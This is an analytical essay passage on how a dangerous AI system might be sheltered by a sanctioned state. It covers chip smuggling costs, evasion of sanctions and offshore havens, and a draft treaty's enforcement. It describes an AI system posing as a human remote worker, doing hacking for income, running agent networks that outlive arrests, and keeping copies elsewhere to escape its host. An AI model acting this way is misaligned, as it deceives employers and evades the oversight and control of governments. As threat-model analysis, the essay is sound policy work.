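OODA Loop's *Nvidia's banned AI chips double in price on China's black market*, which summarises the *Financial Times*, puts the American price of a server with eight of these chips at about $400,000. The Next Web (2026), citing Reuters, puts it at around $550,000. The table divides each price by eight, so the price per chip includes a share of the server. Its last column uses the $1.7 billion that North Korea would have if it kept half of the unfrozen coins.

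| Price of a server in the US | Price per chip | At four times the price | Chips for $6.3bn | Chips for $1.7bn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | $50,000 | $200,000 | 31,500 | 8,500 |
| $550,000 | $69,000 | $275,000 | 22,900 | 6,200 |

On paper, then, one theft could buy tens of thousands of accelerators. Even the smaller sum could fill a site of 5,000 chips.

A premium of 300% is higher than Chinese buyers pay. OODA Loop puts the black-market price of the server at $1.1 million, a premium of 175%, and The Next Web's figures imply about 80%. But Chinese buyers have dozens of sellers, and an isolated host would have fewer.

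Recent prices suggest that chips are the tighter limit for a large order. The Chinese price of a B300 server nearly doubled in 2026 as a crackdown on smuggling cut the supply, according to The Standard's *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*. Strong demand also pushed up the price. The higher price gave smugglers a strong incentive to bring in more chips, but they evidently couldn't bring in enough to meet demand. A rich host that entered this market would mostly be outbidding Chinese companies for the same chips.

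An order for 31,500 chips would equal about 11% of all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers brought into China in 2025. One Chinese vendor described an order for 2,000, and the largest alleged diversion in Epoch AI's list, after Supermicro and Megaspeed, involved about 10,000. The host would need several schemes of that size, or one as large as the alleged diversion of Supermicro servers, which involved around 80,000 chips and led to arrests.

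Money is more likely to be the limit for a poor host with modest plans. At $200,000 each, 5,000 chips would cost $1 billion, more than a quarter of the foreign currency North Korea earned in 2024. Russia could easily pay that much, yet the known evidence suggests that it has obtained at most about 11,800 accelerators since 2022. It may not have wanted more, so this doesn't prove that more chips were unavailable.

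### An AI system that earns its own money

A sanctioned state has to find something to sell, but a host would already have its AI system, which could work remotely as North Korea's programmers do, without needing dormitories or work permits. If 1,000 of the system's 40,000 tasks each earned the $10,000 a month that North Korea expects from an IT worker, the host would make $120 million a year, enough to buy 600 chips at $200,000 each.

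Each job would need the same false papers and facilitators as a North Korean worker's, and these would probably limit the host more than the number of tasks would. 1,000 jobs would keep several large laptop farms busy. Employers can also rent lawful AI systems for much less than a programmer's salary, so the host's system would have to pose as a person to earn human wages, or do work that lawful systems refuse, such as hacking.

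The host might also use AI to evade the sanctions. Arnold studied this possibility for RUSI, with US State Department funding, using interviews with AI experts, official reports and published research. The clearest example from a sanctioned state in his study is North Korea's IT workers, who use AI to get hired. Ordinary criminals have gone further in some ways. In 2024 fraudsters used a fake video call to trick an employee of the engineering firm Arup into sending them nearly $27 million.

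Much of the rest of the study is a forecast. Arnold expects AI to set up and maintain large networks of shell companies, some of them dormant until a new sanction makes them useful. AI could also change how it launders cryptocurrency as tracing tools improve, and choose the false customs description least likely to get smuggled goods inspected at a particular port. He thinks networks of AI agents could keep working after police arrest the people who started them, because each agent is easy to copy.

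These forecasts reasonably assume that AI use will keep growing, and they address a real weakness, the mistakes people make in paperwork. UN investigators once discovered evasion networks through errors in a single ship's registration. But the Binance thieves, who struck after Arnold wrote, seem to have dispersed the stolen coins without an AI agent. Simpler software is already very fast, so AI may add less to laundering than Arnold expects.

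AI would help least with the physical parts of the work. Someone still has to receive the laptop, drive the truck and install the server, and police can arrest that person. Banks are using AI too. A Bank of England survey that Arnold cites found that 75% of British financial firms were using it.

### Offshore finance as an alternative comparison

An outlaw AI host might resemble a tax haven more than North Korea. Nussbaum (2023) argued in *Offshore* that AI companies would move to places with weak rules, much as rich people move their money. In one of his examples, a holding company in Bermuda runs an Irish firm's algorithm in a rented Brazilian data centre to produce election misinformation and sends the profits to Guernsey, so each country sees only part of the business.

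Nussbaum pointed out that shipowners register vessels in countries such as Panama and Liberia to avoid stricter rules elsewhere, and that those countries profit from the business. Ships are huge and easy to track, so he expected AI to be even harder to control. He proposed making technology companies check their customers, as banks must, but warned that enforcement "may not work very well" because efforts against money laundering haven't been very successful.

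The comparison with tax havens is useful for AI systems that some governments consider harmful and others tolerate, but less convincing for one that most governments want shut down. Tax havens survive partly because powerful people in other countries use them and other governments keep trading with them. A data centre also needs a steady supply of electricity and can't move overnight as money can. The United States has already used its control over chips to pressure countries with large data-centre industries, including Malaysia and Singapore.

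Nussbaum's argument suggests that a host might begin as a small territory that uses weak rules to attract AI companies and lawfully accumulates chips for years before anyone calls it an outlaw.

### Outsiders under the draft agreement

Scher and colleagues' draft is unusually explicit about countries that refuse to join. Only members could own or operate AI chips that might contribute to superintelligence. Members would normally refuse to sell non-members AI chips or the machines that make them, and would need permission to sell non-members other advanced chips. Non-members could still rent computing in member countries under supervision, but members could end that access.

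The draft also encourages members to spy on suspicious AI projects in non-member countries. If members found credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence, they would normally start with trade restrictions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb the data centre. They would have to explain publicly what they were attacking and when they would stop, and could not use the threat to take territory or change the government.

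A country that left would still be bound by these rules. It would have to give a year's notice and hand over or disable every cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents, an amount of hardware that cost about $500,000 in 2025. This is meant to stop a member from stockpiling chips and then leaving with them.

The willingness to use force is a major difference from ordinary sanctions. The American blockade cut Iran's oil exports by 89% within months, after years of sanctions had failed to stop them. A large data centre is also a fixed target with a conspicuous power supply. But force works badly against undiscovered sites, and few governments would bomb a country with nuclear weapons. The draft's legal basis is also open to dispute, because it relies on the right of self-defence against armed attack in Article 51 of the UN Charter, and a training run is not an armed attack.

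Scher and colleagues hope that fear of extinction would lead governments to make sacrifices they have avoided in other disputes. This is plausible if governments share the fear. In the sanctions cases, they have often protected their own trade and allowed themselves to make exceptions, as the United States does in its law on buyers of Russian oil.

The draft also fits an outlaw host imperfectly because it is mainly designed to stop the training of new systems, and a host might already have a finished one. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that once merely running a system is dangerous, governments would need much more intrusive controls on ordinary AI use.

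### Whether a regime would want such a guest

A government might shelter an AI system for the income, for help with hacking and weapons, or as something to bargain with. North Korea has endured two decades of sanctions to keep its nuclear weapons, so a regime that saw the system as equally important to its survival might endure sanctions to keep it.

Unlike a nuclear warhead, a dangerous AI system might act on its own. A ruler who fears coups would have good reason to fear a system that could read the security service's messages or influence its officers. Chinese authorities tolerated North Korean IT workers who deceived foreign companies, then reportedly arrested one on suspicion of stealing Chinese military secrets. A host could likewise stop tolerating an AI system that began to threaten the regime.

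The regime would at first have considerable power over the AI system it hosted, because it would control the building, the electricity and the technicians. It could also hand over the chips and the model's files if other governments offered to lift sanctions or provide aid in return. A company or group that brought a system to such a country would face this risk from the day it arrived, and would have a strong reason to keep copies elsewhere.
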